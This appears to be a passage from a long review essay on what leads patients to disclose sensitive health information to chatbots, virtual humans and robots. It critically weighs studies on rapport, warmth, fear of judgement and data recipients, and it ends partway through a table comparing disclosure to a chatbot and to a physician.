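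But small talk doesn't build trust with everyone. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) reports that it made Rea, an on-screen estate agent that Bickmore helped to develop, seem more trustworthy to extroverts. In the paper's own experiment, 30 people talked for 15 to 20 minutes with a voice agent that either did or did not adapt its wording, pace, pitch and loudness to theirs. People who spoke slowly, with more pauses, trusted the agent more when it adapted to them, while people with a faster and louder style were indifferent. The experiment included only 14 slower speakers and did not measure disclosure, but a manner that one patient finds warm could plausibly have no effect on another.

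In Pfeifer and Bickmore's 12-week exercise trial, which allowed more time for a relationship to form, people with an animated counsellor reported less often but more accurately. Reminding users of what they said earlier can also make them uneasy. In a three-week study, Cox had 169 people talk to a chatbot that quoted what they had said in earlier sessions, paraphrased it, or did not mention it. People found the chatbot more intelligent and engaging when it quoted or paraphrased them, but exact quotes also raised privacy concerns.

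Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, asked whether people want a relationship with a chatbot at all. People sometimes confide in strangers on trains because they don't expect to meet them again. The experiment compared a "familiar" chatbot, which introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember the user, with a "stranger" chatbot, which introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not. Each of the 127 participants had two short conversations with one of these chatbots, about a day apart. One conversation was about loneliness and broken relationships, and the other about books, sport, music and cooking. The questions were scripted, and a language model wrote brief acknowledgements of the answers.

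Participants felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the stranger (an average of 5.98 out of 7) than with the familiar chatbot (5.54). The difference came mainly from people who discussed loneliness in their first conversation (5.92 against 5.20). Some of those with the familiar chatbot found its questions intrusive, and one said that less personal questions at the start would have made them more willing to share. Among participants who discussed hobbies first, the difference largely disappeared, and they enjoyed the loneliness conversation more with the familiar chatbot (5.70 against 4.77).

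This agrees with social penetration theory and with Moon's finding about the order of questions. A chatbot that claims to be a companion and immediately asks about painful losses has skipped the stages in which people normally become companions. Many health questionnaires also have to ask sensitive questions at the first visit, because the patient may not complete another. However, comfort rose from the first conversation to the second, and the rise was statistically significant only for the stranger chatbot. If a growing relationship made people comfortable, one would expect comfort to rise more with the familiar chatbot.

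The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because both chatbots described themselves as friendly. The stranger also promised to forget the conversation and not to judge, and either promise could explain why people felt more comfortable with it. People wrote somewhat more to the stranger (84 words against 71), but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how honest they said they had been. Cox and colleagues did not read the answers, so they could not tell whether people had revealed more to the stranger.

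### From friendliness to trust to disclosure

These experiments changed what an agent did, but the view can also be tested by asking people how warm an agent seems and checking whether those who find it warmer are more willing to tell it things. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism, Social Presence* (Li, Luximon and Zhang, 2023) did this with triage agents, which ask about symptoms and direct patients to a suitable doctor. Its 103 participants were Chinese adults who had already used online medical consultations.

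Each participant watched six videos, each about a minute long, in which a hypothetical patient described a mild complaint such as a cough or a stuffy nose. The videos covered every combination of three appearances for the agent (an animated cartoon face, a still portrait or no picture) and two kinds of wording (humanlike or machine-like). With humanlike wording, the agent was called Xiaoling, greeted the patient and said goodbye. With machine-like wording, it was called "service assistant" and used commands such as "start" and "quit".

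Wording made more difference than appearance. Participants rated how likable, sociable and friendly each agent seemed, and humanlike wording raised the average from 4.57 to 5.60 out of 7. Agents with an animated face averaged 5.39, compared with 4.85 for those with no picture. Both cues also increased social presence. Since participants saw the videos in random order, this is good evidence that the cues made the agents seem friendlier.

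Li and colleagues then used a path model to connect these impressions to disclosure. Researchers draw an arrow from each factor to whatever they think it influences, then estimate the strength of each arrow from the correlations in the data. These strengths are standardised, so a path of 0.5 means that a rating one standard deviation higher at the start of the arrow goes with a rating half a standard deviation higher at its end, with the other influences in the model held constant.

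The path coefficients were 0.405 from friendliness to trust, 0.265 from social presence to trust, and 0.675 from trust to the intention to disclose. Multiplying the coefficients along each route shows that friendliness contributes about 0.27 through trust (0.405 × 0.675) and social presence about 0.18 (0.265 × 0.675). Social presence contributes about another 0.07 by reducing worries about privacy, which increases trust. If the model's causal directions are correct, making an agent seem friendlier would make people moderately more willing to disclose information to it.

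The ratings are consistent with friendliness leading to trust and trust leading to disclosure, but the model can't show that the causes run in that order. Unrelated ratings could have counted against the idea. The same correlations could also arise if people who were already happy to give their details to a medical app felt better about its agent. And because the same people gave all the ratings, on the same seven-point scale, just after the same videos, a good mood or a habit of rating generously could also have raised all of them together.

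The experiment allowed a more direct test. Participants rated their intention to disclose after every video, so their ratings for the friendly and machine-like agents could be compared. Li and colleagues compared the agents on friendliness, social presence and how human they seemed, but not on disclosure. Participants also only watched somebody else mention a cough and said what they would be likely to do, rather than disclosing anything themselves.

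### Casual and formal chatbots

In two experiments published in 2022, Cox and Wei Tsang Ooi compared a casual chatbot with a formal one. This comes closer to testing whether a friendlier manner changes people's answers.

In the first experiment, 187 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot helping a customer find life insurance. The chatbot asked for the customer's income, credit score or medical history. Participants imagined themselves as the customer and rated the chatbot's warmth, its competence and how likely they would be to disclose the information. In the second experiment, 156 people talked to a chatbot about flossing their teeth. It asked what stopped them from flossing and what might help. Both versions used the same wording for the questions and differed only in the text leading up to them.

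| Average result | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Request for medical history: warmth (out of 7) | 4.85 | 4.83 |
| Request for medical history: competence (out of 7) | 4.56 | 5.40 |
| Request for medical history: likelihood of disclosing (out of 7) | 3.51 | 3.48 |
| Flossing conversation: warmth (out of 7) | 5.31 | 4.71 |
| Flossing conversation: competence (out of 7) | 4.61 | 4.57 |
| Flossing conversation: words written | 19.7 | 19.8 |

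The type of information requested affected willingness to disclose far more than the chatbot's style did. Participants were fairly likely to disclose their income (5.21), less likely to disclose their credit score (4.39) and least likely to disclose their medical history (3.50). Style had no detectable effect on any of these. For medical history, the formal chatbot seemed considerably more competent but no less warm, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about warmth. It counts more against the view that competence matters most, since participants were no more willing to disclose their medical history to the chatbot that seemed more competent. Ashrafi and colleagues found something similar with medical clothing.

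In the flossing experiment, the casual chatbot seemed warmer, but people wrote no more to it than to the formal one. Among the 112 people who did not floss every day, those with the formal chatbot described more specific obstacles and more practical remedies. The main difference was that they gave fewer useless answers, such as "yes" when asked what stopped them.

This doesn't show that warmth makes answers worse. Cox measured formality by counting parts of speech, and a text counted as more formal if it had more nouns and fewer words like "this" or "later", whose meaning depends on context. People often copy the style of whoever they are talking to. The formal chatbot may have got more specific answers because it was more specific, in which case a friendly chatbot that wrote precisely might do just as well. Flossing is also a mild topic. Few people need a warm listener to admit they forget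 to floss, and being specific about it isn't the same as being candid about something shameful.

### Liking an agent and telling it things

The main objection to this view is that warmth may make people like an agent more without changing what they tell it. The flossing experiment fits this objection, and so does the interview by Kang and Gratch, in which people revealed no more to the interviewers they found more likable. Ravichander and Black found no reliable linear relationship between how much users disclosed and whether they wanted to talk to the bot again. The clearest support for a link between friendliness and disclosure comes from Li and colleagues, who measured only intentions.

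Defenders of this view can reply that people are poor judges of what leads them to disclose. If social habits are mindless, an agent's nod or personal disclosure could encourage people to disclose without their noticing it or feeling any warmer towards the agent. Some evidence for this comes from interactions between humans. In 1973, Valerian Derlega and colleagues found that people disclosed more to someone who had disclosed more to them, whether or not they liked that person. Cox also cites experiments in which people disclosed more to a mental health chatbot that talked about itself, and gave better answers to a chatbot that used active listening than to one that gave generic replies.

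This is a good reply, but it changes the view. If reciprocity and attentive feedback work whether or not people find the agent warm, designers should focus on how the agent conducts the conversation, and a kind face or cheerful tone may add little. A serious manner might even work better in some settings. Cox cites a study in which people in high-stakes job interviews were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive chatbot than in a warm, cheerful one, though job applicants and patients have different things to fear.

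Another reply is that patients who enjoy talking to an agent may come back, and so tell it more over several months even if they tell it no more on any one day. The participants who discussed their hobbies first with the familiar chatbot were keener to continue than those who did so with the stranger. But the patients who come back may not be the ones with the most to tell. In the comparison that Northeastern University described, the character retained non-drinkers better than drinkers.

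## The view that people disclose because no one is judging them

On the third view, people hide shameful things because somebody will think less of them, so they tell more to a machine, which can't judge them. A patient can find a human interviewer kind and still not want to look bad in front of them. The kindness may even make an admission harder, because the patient now has the interviewer's good opinion to lose. If this view is right, a virtual character's warmth and competence matter much less than the fact that no person is there.

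The most common reason in Levy's survey supports this view. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reviews a long line of research on computer forms that also supports it. Weisband and Kiesler pooled earlier studies in 1996 and found that people disclosed more to computers than in traditional assessments. The difference was largest for things that were illegal, unethical or stigmatised, where shame should matter most. People have also reported more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on questionnaires they filled in themselves than in face-to-face interviews.

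Some patients expect to feel less judged by a chatbot. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* quotes an interviewee who thought that people discussing sexual health with a chatbot would not feel "that kind of shame because they're talking to a robot".

Gratch and colleagues distinguish the "mere presence" of another person in the room from people's "mere belief" that someone is judging their answers as they give them. A survey technique that Turner and colleagues described in 1992 separates the two. The interviewer reads a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. The interviewer is still in the room and somebody will read the sheet later, but people answer more honestly than they do when the interviewer hears their answers. This result is also the best reply to the objection that a doctor will read a patient's answers anyway.

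### One interviewer, two explanations

Gratch and colleagues tested the effect of belief on its own. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for an interview with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. She began with easy questions, such as where the participant was from, and then asked about symptoms, such as trouble sleeping. She ended with pleasant topics, such as what the participant was most proud of. As she listened, she nodded and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

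The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing the character's lines. Within each group, a hidden operator actually chose the replies for some people, and software chose them for the rest. Everyone met the same character, with no one else in the room. This let the researchers separate the effect of what people believed from the effect of how the character behaved.

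Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared the interviewer would think badly of them, and another measured impression management, the effort to look good to others.

| Average score | Told it was a computer | Told it was a human | Reported effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a bad opinion | 16.54 | 18.61 | 0.75 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 0.37 |
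| Ease of use (higher is better) | 72.46 | 68.54 | 0.30 |

An effect size of 0.37 means that the groups' averages were 0.37 standard deviations apart. The effect size of 0.75 for fear looks like a mistake, because the test statistic that Gratch and colleagues report for it implies about 0.4, whereas their other effect sizes roughly match their test statistics. So belief seems to have had a modest effect on both fear and impression management. The result for impression management was at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and the result for ease of use fell short of it.

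Whether software or a human operator controlled the character had no detectable effect on fear or impression management. The character was harder to use when software controlled it, because the software made more errors than the human operators. These errors did not make people more guarded, which is weak evidence against the view that competence matters most.

The researchers' journal version added measures that did not rely on self-report. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, summarise research of this kind, in which people who believed they were dealing with a computer displayed their emotions more intensely and raters judged them more willing to disclose. In the journal version, the researchers measured sadness from facial expressions. This is useful support because people can control their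 faces less easily than their answers to a questionnaire.

Medical Xpress (2014) reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms" when they thought no human was observing. The experiment did not show this, because nobody checked the participants' answers for accuracy. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that their conference paper has only self-reports of people's inclination to disclose. Someone who is less afraid will probably say more, but a modest drop in fear might not change what they say about their drinking.

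The researchers also excluded 85 of the 239 participants from the analysis. They excluded 21 because the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed, and most of the rest for answering wrongly when asked whether a human or a computer had controlled the character. Excluding people who did not believe what they were told makes sense when testing the effect of that belief. However, it may have undone the random assignment, because people who accept that a hidden human controls the character may differ from those who accept that a computer does.

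A more basic problem is that the human in this experiment was a stranger who watched from another room, unseen, and spoke through a virtual character she controlled. Her role was very different from a doctor's. One participant complained, "I don't even know these people." Another said they would have felt more comfortable if nobody had been watching. These remarks show that people dislike being watched by a stranger they can't see, but they may not mind a nurse they have met and whose job is to help them.

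### Reporting symptoms after deployment

The experiment compared one character with itself, so it couldn't show whether people disclose more to the character than on a form. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, compared a character with a form among American service members. Service members who return from a deployment fill in an official health form, and their answers go into their military records. Many worry that they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

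In the first study, 24 members of the Colorado National Guard answered questions after a year in Afghanistan about three core symptoms: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, and being constantly on guard. Each person answered on the official form, on an anonymised computer version, and in an interview with a virtual human much like SimSensei. On average they reported 0.79 symptoms to the virtual human, significantly more than the 0.25 on the official form and the 0.33 on the anonymised version. The results from the two forms did not differ significantly.

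The questions differed, though. The forms had yes-or-no questions, while the interviewer asked people to describe recent times when they had felt "jumpy or easily startled", which suggests that they had felt that way. Two coders then classified each spoken reply as a yes or a no.

In the second study, of 126 service members and veterans, Lucas and colleagues put the interviewer's wording on the anonymised form. The gap shrank to 1.21 symptoms against 1.05 and was no longer significant (p = 0.08). It was clear among people who had scored low on a separate checklist of trauma symptoms (0.53 against 0.17) but absent among those who had scored high (1.92 against 1.95).

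Lucas and colleagues suggest that some of the low scorers were hiding symptoms on paper and opened up to the interviewer. That may be so, but people with mild symptoms are also the most likely to give different answers aloud and on a form. Someone who had one bad dream last month might tick "no" on a form, yet mention the dream when asked to talk about it, and a coder would count it. Some of the pattern could also be a statistical artefact, because people selected for low scores on one form will tend to score low on a similar form filled in at the same sitting, and somewhat higher on a different kind of measure.

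Everyone also completed the anonymised form before the interview, so the form may have reminded them of things they then told the interviewer. Lucas and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this explanation or an effect of asking open questions.

Even taken at face value, the results don't fit this view well. Nobody was judging the soldiers while they filled in the anonymised form, so if removing the judge were enough, they should have disclosed as much on the form as they did to the interviewer. Lucas and colleagues draw the same conclusion and attribute the difference to rapport in addition to anonymity. Their position combines the second and third views, in that the ideal interviewer responds like a person while the patient knows that no person is there.

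### Whether a face brings the judge back

Worrying about a listener's opinion is a social habit, and if Nass and Moon are right, people may carry it over to machines. A patient who knows that the character is only software might still feel watched by it. The more human the character looks and acts, the more patients could feel judged, as they might with a person.

The clearest support for this idea comes from a 2013 survey experiment by Lind and colleagues, which asked people about drinking, drug use, sexual behaviour, exercise and religious attendance. According to *Beyond Likeability*, respondents disclosed more to an automated interviewer than to a human one only when the automated interviewer was a voice without a face. When it had a face, their answers differed little, if at all, from those given to a human.

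A chatbot may make people feel judged even without a face. In 2018 Schuetzler and colleagues compared chatbots that did or did not have a visible character, and that did or did not respond to what people said. According to ANZCTR's *Computer's human-likeness and its effects on willingness to disclose health-relevant information* (2022), a trial registration that drew on their work, a responsive chatbot with no visible character led people to give more socially desirable answers about how often they had been intoxicated in the past month. The effect size was close to f = 0.25, meaning the chatbot's design accounted for about 6% of the variation in answers. The result concerns one sensitive question and could be due to chance, but it counts against the idea that making an agent a better conversationalist encourages candour. The attentiveness that the warmth view recommends could also make a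 chatbot seem more like someone who has an opinion of the patient.

Robots allow a stronger version of the same test, because they can share a room with the person. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) had 113 people discuss their health habits with a machine modelled on a nursing robot called Pearl. Some talked to the robot itself, which stood about a metre away. Others talked to the same robot by live video on a large screen, or to an animated copy of it on either a monitor or the large screen. The machine spoke its questions aloud and everyone typed their answers. Some questions were about exercise and flossing, and others were more uncomfortable, such as whether the participant had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings.

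People wrote more about their own bad behaviour to the animated copy (an average of 28.6 words on the monitor and 22.6 on the large screen) than to the robot (16.3 words by video and 15.7 in the room). People with the robot also tended to deny the behaviour more, but the difference was not significant. They wrote about as little to the robot on video as to the one in the room, so they may have been reacting to the idea of a real robot more than to having one nearby.

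Dislike of the robot does not explain why people held back. They spent longer with it than with the animated copy, and their attitudes were most positive towards the robot in the room. In *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, a summary of a later paper on the experiment, Wright (2021) reports that people also rated this robot highest on traits such as trustworthiness and competence. They treated the animated copy more like an administrative process that needed their details. The robot they found most trustworthy and competent was therefore among the machines they told least about their faults, which is a problem for the first two views. Distraction may partly explain this, because people also remembered less of what the robot in the room had told them.

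A virtual human's face could matter more as patients get used to it. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which socially desirable answers increased over time among people who used a virtual human and decreased among those who used a text-based system. Perhaps people become more concerned with how they come across when they see the same face every week.

### A questionnaire, a chatbot and a digital human

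Researchers at the University of Auckland designed a trial to compare these possibilities. According to its registration with the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), they planned to randomly assign at least 159 adults aged 18 to 35 to an online questionnaire, a chatbot or a "digital human". All three would ask the same 24 questions in the same order, with the participant alone in a private clinic room. Eighteen questions had fixed answers and covered subjects such as vegetables, cannabis, sexual risks, drunk driving and loneliness. The other six were open questions about recent emotional events.

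The digital human was an animated young woman who spoke, kept eye contact and moved her head and shoulders. The chatbot wrote its messages beside a still picture of a humanlike character. Both acknowledged people's answers in general terms, while the questionnaire gave no acknowledgements. The researchers supplied their results in August 2024, and MedPath reproduces a summary of them.

| Outcome | Digital human | Chatbot | Questionnaire |
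|---|---|---|---|
| Socially desirable answers about loneliness | Most | In between | Fewest |
| People who refused a sensitive question | Most | Fewest | In between |
| Socially desirable answers about sexual risks | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Length of account of a stressful event | Longest | Shorter | Shorter |
| Length of accounts of conflict and sadness | No difference | No difference | No difference |
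| Length of accounts of happy events | Longest | In between | Shortest |

The first two rows support the idea that adding a face makes people feel judged again. People admitted to less loneliness in front of the digital human, and they were more likely to refuse a sensitive question from it than from the chatbot. The participants' own accounts also support this idea. People in all three groups said they felt more comfortable answering a machine than a person because they worried less about judgement. But some people with the digital human still felt evaluated, which the researchers did not find in the other two groups.

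Other results fit this view less well. A stranger might think worse of someone for taking sexual risks than for being lonely, so fear of judgement should have distorted answers about sex at least as much as answers about loneliness. The researchers found no difference in the answers about sex. The questionnaire also did not have the fewest refusals, even though it involved no face or conversation. With this many outcomes, some differences would probably arise by chance, and the summary gives no averages to show how large the differences were.

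The longer accounts may be due to speaking rather than warmth. People spoke to the digital human but typed their answers to the chatbot and the questionnaire, and most people produce more words when they talk than when they type. People who used the digital human or the chatbot did describe a sense of rapport, which seems to support the warmth view. A fair test of the face would need a group who spoke their answers to a machine without one, like Lind's faceless interviewer.

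Perceived human-likeness did not explain the differences between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to. People rated the chatbot as more humanlike than the digital human. Some found the digital human eerie, or said it had raised their hopes for the technology and then disappointed them. Some felt they were "talking to no one".

This finding complicates the argument about faces, because if a human face inhibits people by seeming human, the chatbot should have inhibited them most. A defender of the argument could reply that people can feel watched by eyes they would call fake if asked. That is consistent with Nass and Moon's account of mindless habits and with the pressure some participants reported. If so, researchers can't use ratings of human-likeness to predict which characters will make people self-conscious, and would need another way to predict it before building the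 character.

### When a human picture or name helped

In two other studies, people said more to a chatbot that seemed more human. Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, had 178 people, mostly under 35, answer questions online from a chatbot that had a slightly stylised photograph of a woman, a drawing of a robot, or no picture. When the chatbot asked what they were most scared of, people gave longer answers to the one with the woman's face than to the other two, although the researchers had expected her face to inhibit them. Coders also rated those answers as deeper, using a scale that covered such things as shame, sensitive details and admissions of failure.

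This happened with only one of the four open questions, the one about fears. The others asked what people liked to do with friends or family, why they loved someone, and what they disliked most about their looks. The question about looks seems at least as embarrassing as the one about fears, yet the picture had no detectable effect on answers to it. Stock and colleagues ran many comparisons, so an effect on one question out of four is weak evidence.

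Another of their results points the opposite way. People reported offering their seat to a stranger more often when the question came with the woman's picture than when there was no picture (p = 0.006). People were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups had presumably offered their seats about equally often. A more likely explanation is that those who saw the woman were trying to look good, which is the effect the researchers had expected a human face to have.

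The second study used no pictures. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, compared what people disclosed to a chatbot introduced as a chatbot and to one introduced as a human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that each of 22 participants talked to "Chatbot D12" and to "Sam", a supposed research assistant, in random order. Both followed the same script, with questions about health, work, social life and personal goals. People wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting.

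This appears to contradict Gratch and colleagues, whose participants were more guarded when they believed a human was involved. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the discrepancy. The questions from Sam and D12 were fairly neutral, so people had little to be ashamed of, and they may have written more to Sam out of politeness. They also talked to Sam directly, whereas the human in the earlier experiment was hidden behind a character. Finally, most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the study shows the effect of a human name and introduction more than the effect of believing that a human is listening.

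People rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, in what they wrote to it, so the extra words did not go with warmer feelings or more emotional answers. The study had 22 participants, too few to support firm conclusions about any of these results.

Human-like cues may lead people both to say more and to present themselves more favourably, which could reconcile these studies. *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, describes an experiment by Rhim and colleagues in which people answered a survey from a chatbot. Those who used a humanised chatbot spent longer with it, disclosed more about themselves and showed more social desirability bias than those who used a plainer one. A face or a name might therefore help when a clinic asks about a stressful month but do harm when it asks how often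 the patient got drunk. Stock's results fit this explanation, since most people can describe a fear without looking bad, and so do the Auckland results for loneliness and stressful events. The answers about sexual risks don't fit, and nobody seems to have designed an experiment to test the idea directly.

### Less fear without more disclosure

The view also predicts that people will prefer a machine when a subject is shameful enough, but when researchers ask, people often say they would prefer a human. *Comparison of disclosure/concealment of medical information given to conversational agents* reports that 148 German participants would rather disclose medical information to a physician than to a conversational agent. The University of Otago (2021) described a study in which people mostly preferred disclosing to a human rather than an avatar, although the preference nearly disappeared for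 depression and anxiety.

Alsaad and colleagues tested the prediction with 373 people, who imagined telling someone that they felt disconnected from their friends and family. The reply ended, "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some people imagined talking to a doctor in person, some saw a screenshot of a chat with a doctor, and some saw the same chat with a bot. People were no less inhibited with the bot than with the doctor. Their stated willingness to disclose averaged 3.85 with the bot, 4.23 with the doctor by chat and 4.78 with the doctor in person. The gap between the bot and the doctor in person was moderately large (d = 0.59), but the gap between the bot and the doctor by chat was not significant.

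The comparison by chat is weaker than it looks, because many people in that group thought the doctor was a machine. Their agreement with a statement to that effect averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92 among people who saw the bot. Participants also only imagined the consultation. Someone who imagines confessing to a chatbot may think first of its drawbacks, and may discover how little they fear being judged by it only when they use one. Still, the experiment concerned hallucinations, a highly stigmatised symptom for which a machine should have had its greatest advantage.

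In this experiment, people who felt less inhibited were also more willing to disclose, and the correlation was strong (0.88). This could mean that fear of judgement matters as much as this view implies, and that the imagined bot did nothing to reduce it. A correlation that high could equally mean that the two sets of questions measured nearly the same thing.

*Digital confessions* describes an experiment with 286 people in which those disclosing to a chatbot feared judgement less than those disclosing to a human, as the view predicts. But they also trusted the chatbot less, and they rated their disclosures as no more or less intimate. The lower trust may have cancelled out the effect of the reduced fear. The only factor that directly affected these intimacy ratings was how anonymous people felt. People can feel more anonymous with a human stranger than with a machine that keeps records under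 their name.

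## The view that disclosure depends on who receives the data

The fourth view is that what patients disclose depends mainly on who will read, store and use their answers, rather than on the character asking the questions. Suppose the same animated woman asks the same question on a hospital's tablet, at a medical examination for a new job, and in a free phone app. Even if she seemed equally kind and capable each time, and no other person was in the room, many people would answer her differently because a different organisation would receive the answer.

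This view can explain some results that the other views have trouble explaining. Medical clothing did not make Ashrafi's participants detectably more comfortable sharing information, and a white coat doesn't change who reads the answers. Patients answered almost every compulsory question with or without Mia, and the same clinic received their answers either way. Some people in Levy's survey had withheld things to keep them out of their medical record, and a friendlier listener would not have changed where the answers went.

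### Weighing the gain against the risk

Researchers call this trade-off the privacy calculus. *Privacy Concerns About Health Information Disclosure in Mobile Health* gives it as a formula, in which the value of disclosing something is its benefit, such as useful treatment, minus its harm, such as a leak. Patients disclose only if the result is positive.

Suppose a patient is asked "Have you used illegal drugs in the past year?" and the true answer is yes. Anderson and Agarwal (2011), in *The Digitization of Healthcare*, note that information about substance abuse can lead to stigma, discrimination, prosecution and job loss. For simplicity, assume this patient worries only about embarrassment and losing a job, and that losing the job would be a loss of 100 points. The expected loss from that risk is 100 points multiplied by the probability of losing the job. All the numbers are invented.

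| Recipient of the answer | Benefit | Chance of losing the job | Cost of that risk | Embarrassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10 | 2% | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Employer | 0 | 50% | 50 | 5 | −55 |
| App company | 2 | 5% | 5 | 0 | −3 |

The patient tells the doctor about the drug because the doctor can then avoid prescribing something that interacts with it. The employer offers nothing in return and could dismiss the patient. The app company offers some general advice, but the patient doesn't know where the data will go. Data protection law may restrict where it goes, but the patient has to trust the company to obey the law.

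In this example, if a friendlier character removed all the embarrassment, the total would rise to +8 for the doctor and −50 for the employer, and the patient would make the same choices. But if embarrassment in front of the doctor subtracted 12 points, the patient would start at −4, and a kind character could change the decision. On this view, then, the character has some influence, mostly over people who are already close to telling.

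People do not actually make these calculations. *Sharing intention of electronic health records in online health communities* notes that people sometimes give up their privacy for a small gift. Concern about privacy also poorly predicts what people will agree to. Anderson and Agarwal asked 1,089 American adults how willing they would be to give access to their electronic health information in 27 imagined situations. The situations varied in who wanted the information (a hospital, a drug company or a government agency), what kind they wanted (general, genetic or mental health) and why (patient care, research or marketing). The correlation between willingness and concern about the privacy of electronic records was only −0.06. Trust in electronic storage predicted willingness much better (0.45).

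The purpose of the request did matter, as the calculus implies. Privacy concerns did less to reduce people's willingness to allow access to their records when the information was for patient care than when it was for research or marketing. However, deciding whether to allow access to records is different from deciding whether to admit something to a questioner.

### The same questions with and without a name

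A study of British troops comes closer to that decision. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) gave a mental health questionnaire to 611 people deployed in Iraq. Every other copy had spaces for the person's name, address, date of birth and service number, and the rest were anonymous. The researchers promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers, and everyone sealed their questionnaire in an envelope.

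Of those who filled in the anonymous version, 4.8% had scores suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.7% of those who gave their names. No agent or interviewer was involved, so the difference can't come from anyone's manner. It suggests that some people held back because someone could trace their answers to them, despite a promise of confidentiality.

However, the percentages represent only 15 and 5 people, and the difference was not significant for the more common symptoms of mental disorder (22.9% against 18.1%). Lucas and colleagues studied a much smaller group of American soldiers and found no significant difference between the official form and an anonymised one.

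It is also unclear what the British troops feared. Those given the anonymous version were more likely to agree that seeking help would make them seem weak (46.6% against 34.2%), but no more likely to agree that it would affect their career (41.8% against 41.1%). If anonymity had mainly freed people to mention practical risks, agreement about careers would probably have risen too. The troops may have been hiding whatever made them look weak, which would fit the third view at least as well as this one.

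### A roundabout way of telling the doctor

Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to virtual assistants in *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure*. They had hoped that patients would tell an assistant more than they would tell a doctor, and thought that clinics might then have a moral duty to use one. They ran a series of online surveys, the first three with students at the University of Cincinnati.

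In the first survey, 113 students imagined visiting a new doctor who needed their health history. They expected to be least comfortable and least truthful about their social history, which included sex, drugs and risky behaviour. This showed that an imaginary visit could make some topics feel more sensitive than others, which the survey was meant to check.

In the second survey, 77 students said whether they would rather give each part of their history to a doctor or to a virtual assistant. On average they preferred the doctor for everything except social history, where they had no clear preference. Most individual answers, however, strongly favoured one or the other. Some students did want the assistant, though not because they were especially uncomfortable with the subject.

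In the third survey, 144 students reported how truthful they would be with medical staff and with an assistant. They expected to be slightly less truthful with the assistant (a coefficient of −0.264, p = 0.003). This difference was about a fifth as large as the difference between how truthful they expected to be about allergies and about sex. The exception was sexual health, where they leaned towards being more truthful with the assistant, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

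This survey also varied who would receive the information, so it tests the fourth view more directly than the comparison of doctor and machine does. Half of the students imagined a doctor who would use the history to care for them. The other half imagined a medical visit for a new job, after which the doctor would tell the employer how to insure them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how truthful they expected to be.

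This result is weaker evidence against the view than it looks, because the test was unfair. The students with the new job read that the employer would not punish them for having any illness, but might punish or fire them for giving inaccurate information. Real applicants usually fear being punished for an illness more than for an inaccurate answer. In terms of the worked example, the researchers had removed most of the downside of telling the employer and added a downside to lying.

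Jorgenson and colleagues explain their results by arguing that patients mostly hide things because they fear the clinician's judgement, and that an assistant has to pass their answers on to the clinician for the answers to help the patient. Patients may therefore see the assistant as "just a roundabout way of telling a doctor or nurse".

The argument is plausible, but it would also rule out any benefit from paper forms and sealed answer sheets, which do lead people to admit more. People seem to care about who will eventually know, and separately about having to tell someone now. An assistant could make the telling easier even if it doesn't change who eventually knows.

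Jorgenson and colleagues also respond to the 2014 experiment by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in which people were less afraid of disclosing when they believed a computer ran the virtual interviewer. They object that the effects were small. Observers' ratings of willingness to disclose, for example, differed by about 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3. They also object that an unseen human was an awkward comparison, which could exaggerate the benefit of a machine.

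The second objection is stronger. A difference that spans a small fraction of a scale can still be meaningful if most people score close together. The students' loss of truthfulness with an assistant was also small, and they only predicted it.

In a fourth survey, 300 Americans judged a nurse or a virtual assistant who used a patient's history to act on suspected abuse, a contagious illness or a risk of suicide. They rated the assistant's action as less ethical than the nurse's by about one point out of seven. People may mind more when a machine acts on an answer than when it only collects it, though the survey didn't cover whether this would make them disclose less.

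### What people would tell a machine

Two other studies asked people what they would disclose to a doctor or a machine. In *Comparison of disclosure/concealment of medical information given to conversational agents*, Nicholas Frick and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 148 Germans into two groups. One group saw a sample conversation with a medical chatbot and rated how fully they would discuss eight subjects with it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). The other group answered the same questions about a physician. The averages were 2.14 for the chatbot and 2.66 for the physician, a moderate difference (d = 0.47).

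| Subject | Chatbot | Physician | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal drugs | 1.33 | 2.17 | Yes |
| Sexual behaviour | 1.43 | 2.26 | Yes |
| Prescription drugs prescribed to someone else or to nobody | 1.73 | 2.50 | Yes |
| Over-the-counter medicines | 2.43 | 2.94 | Yes |
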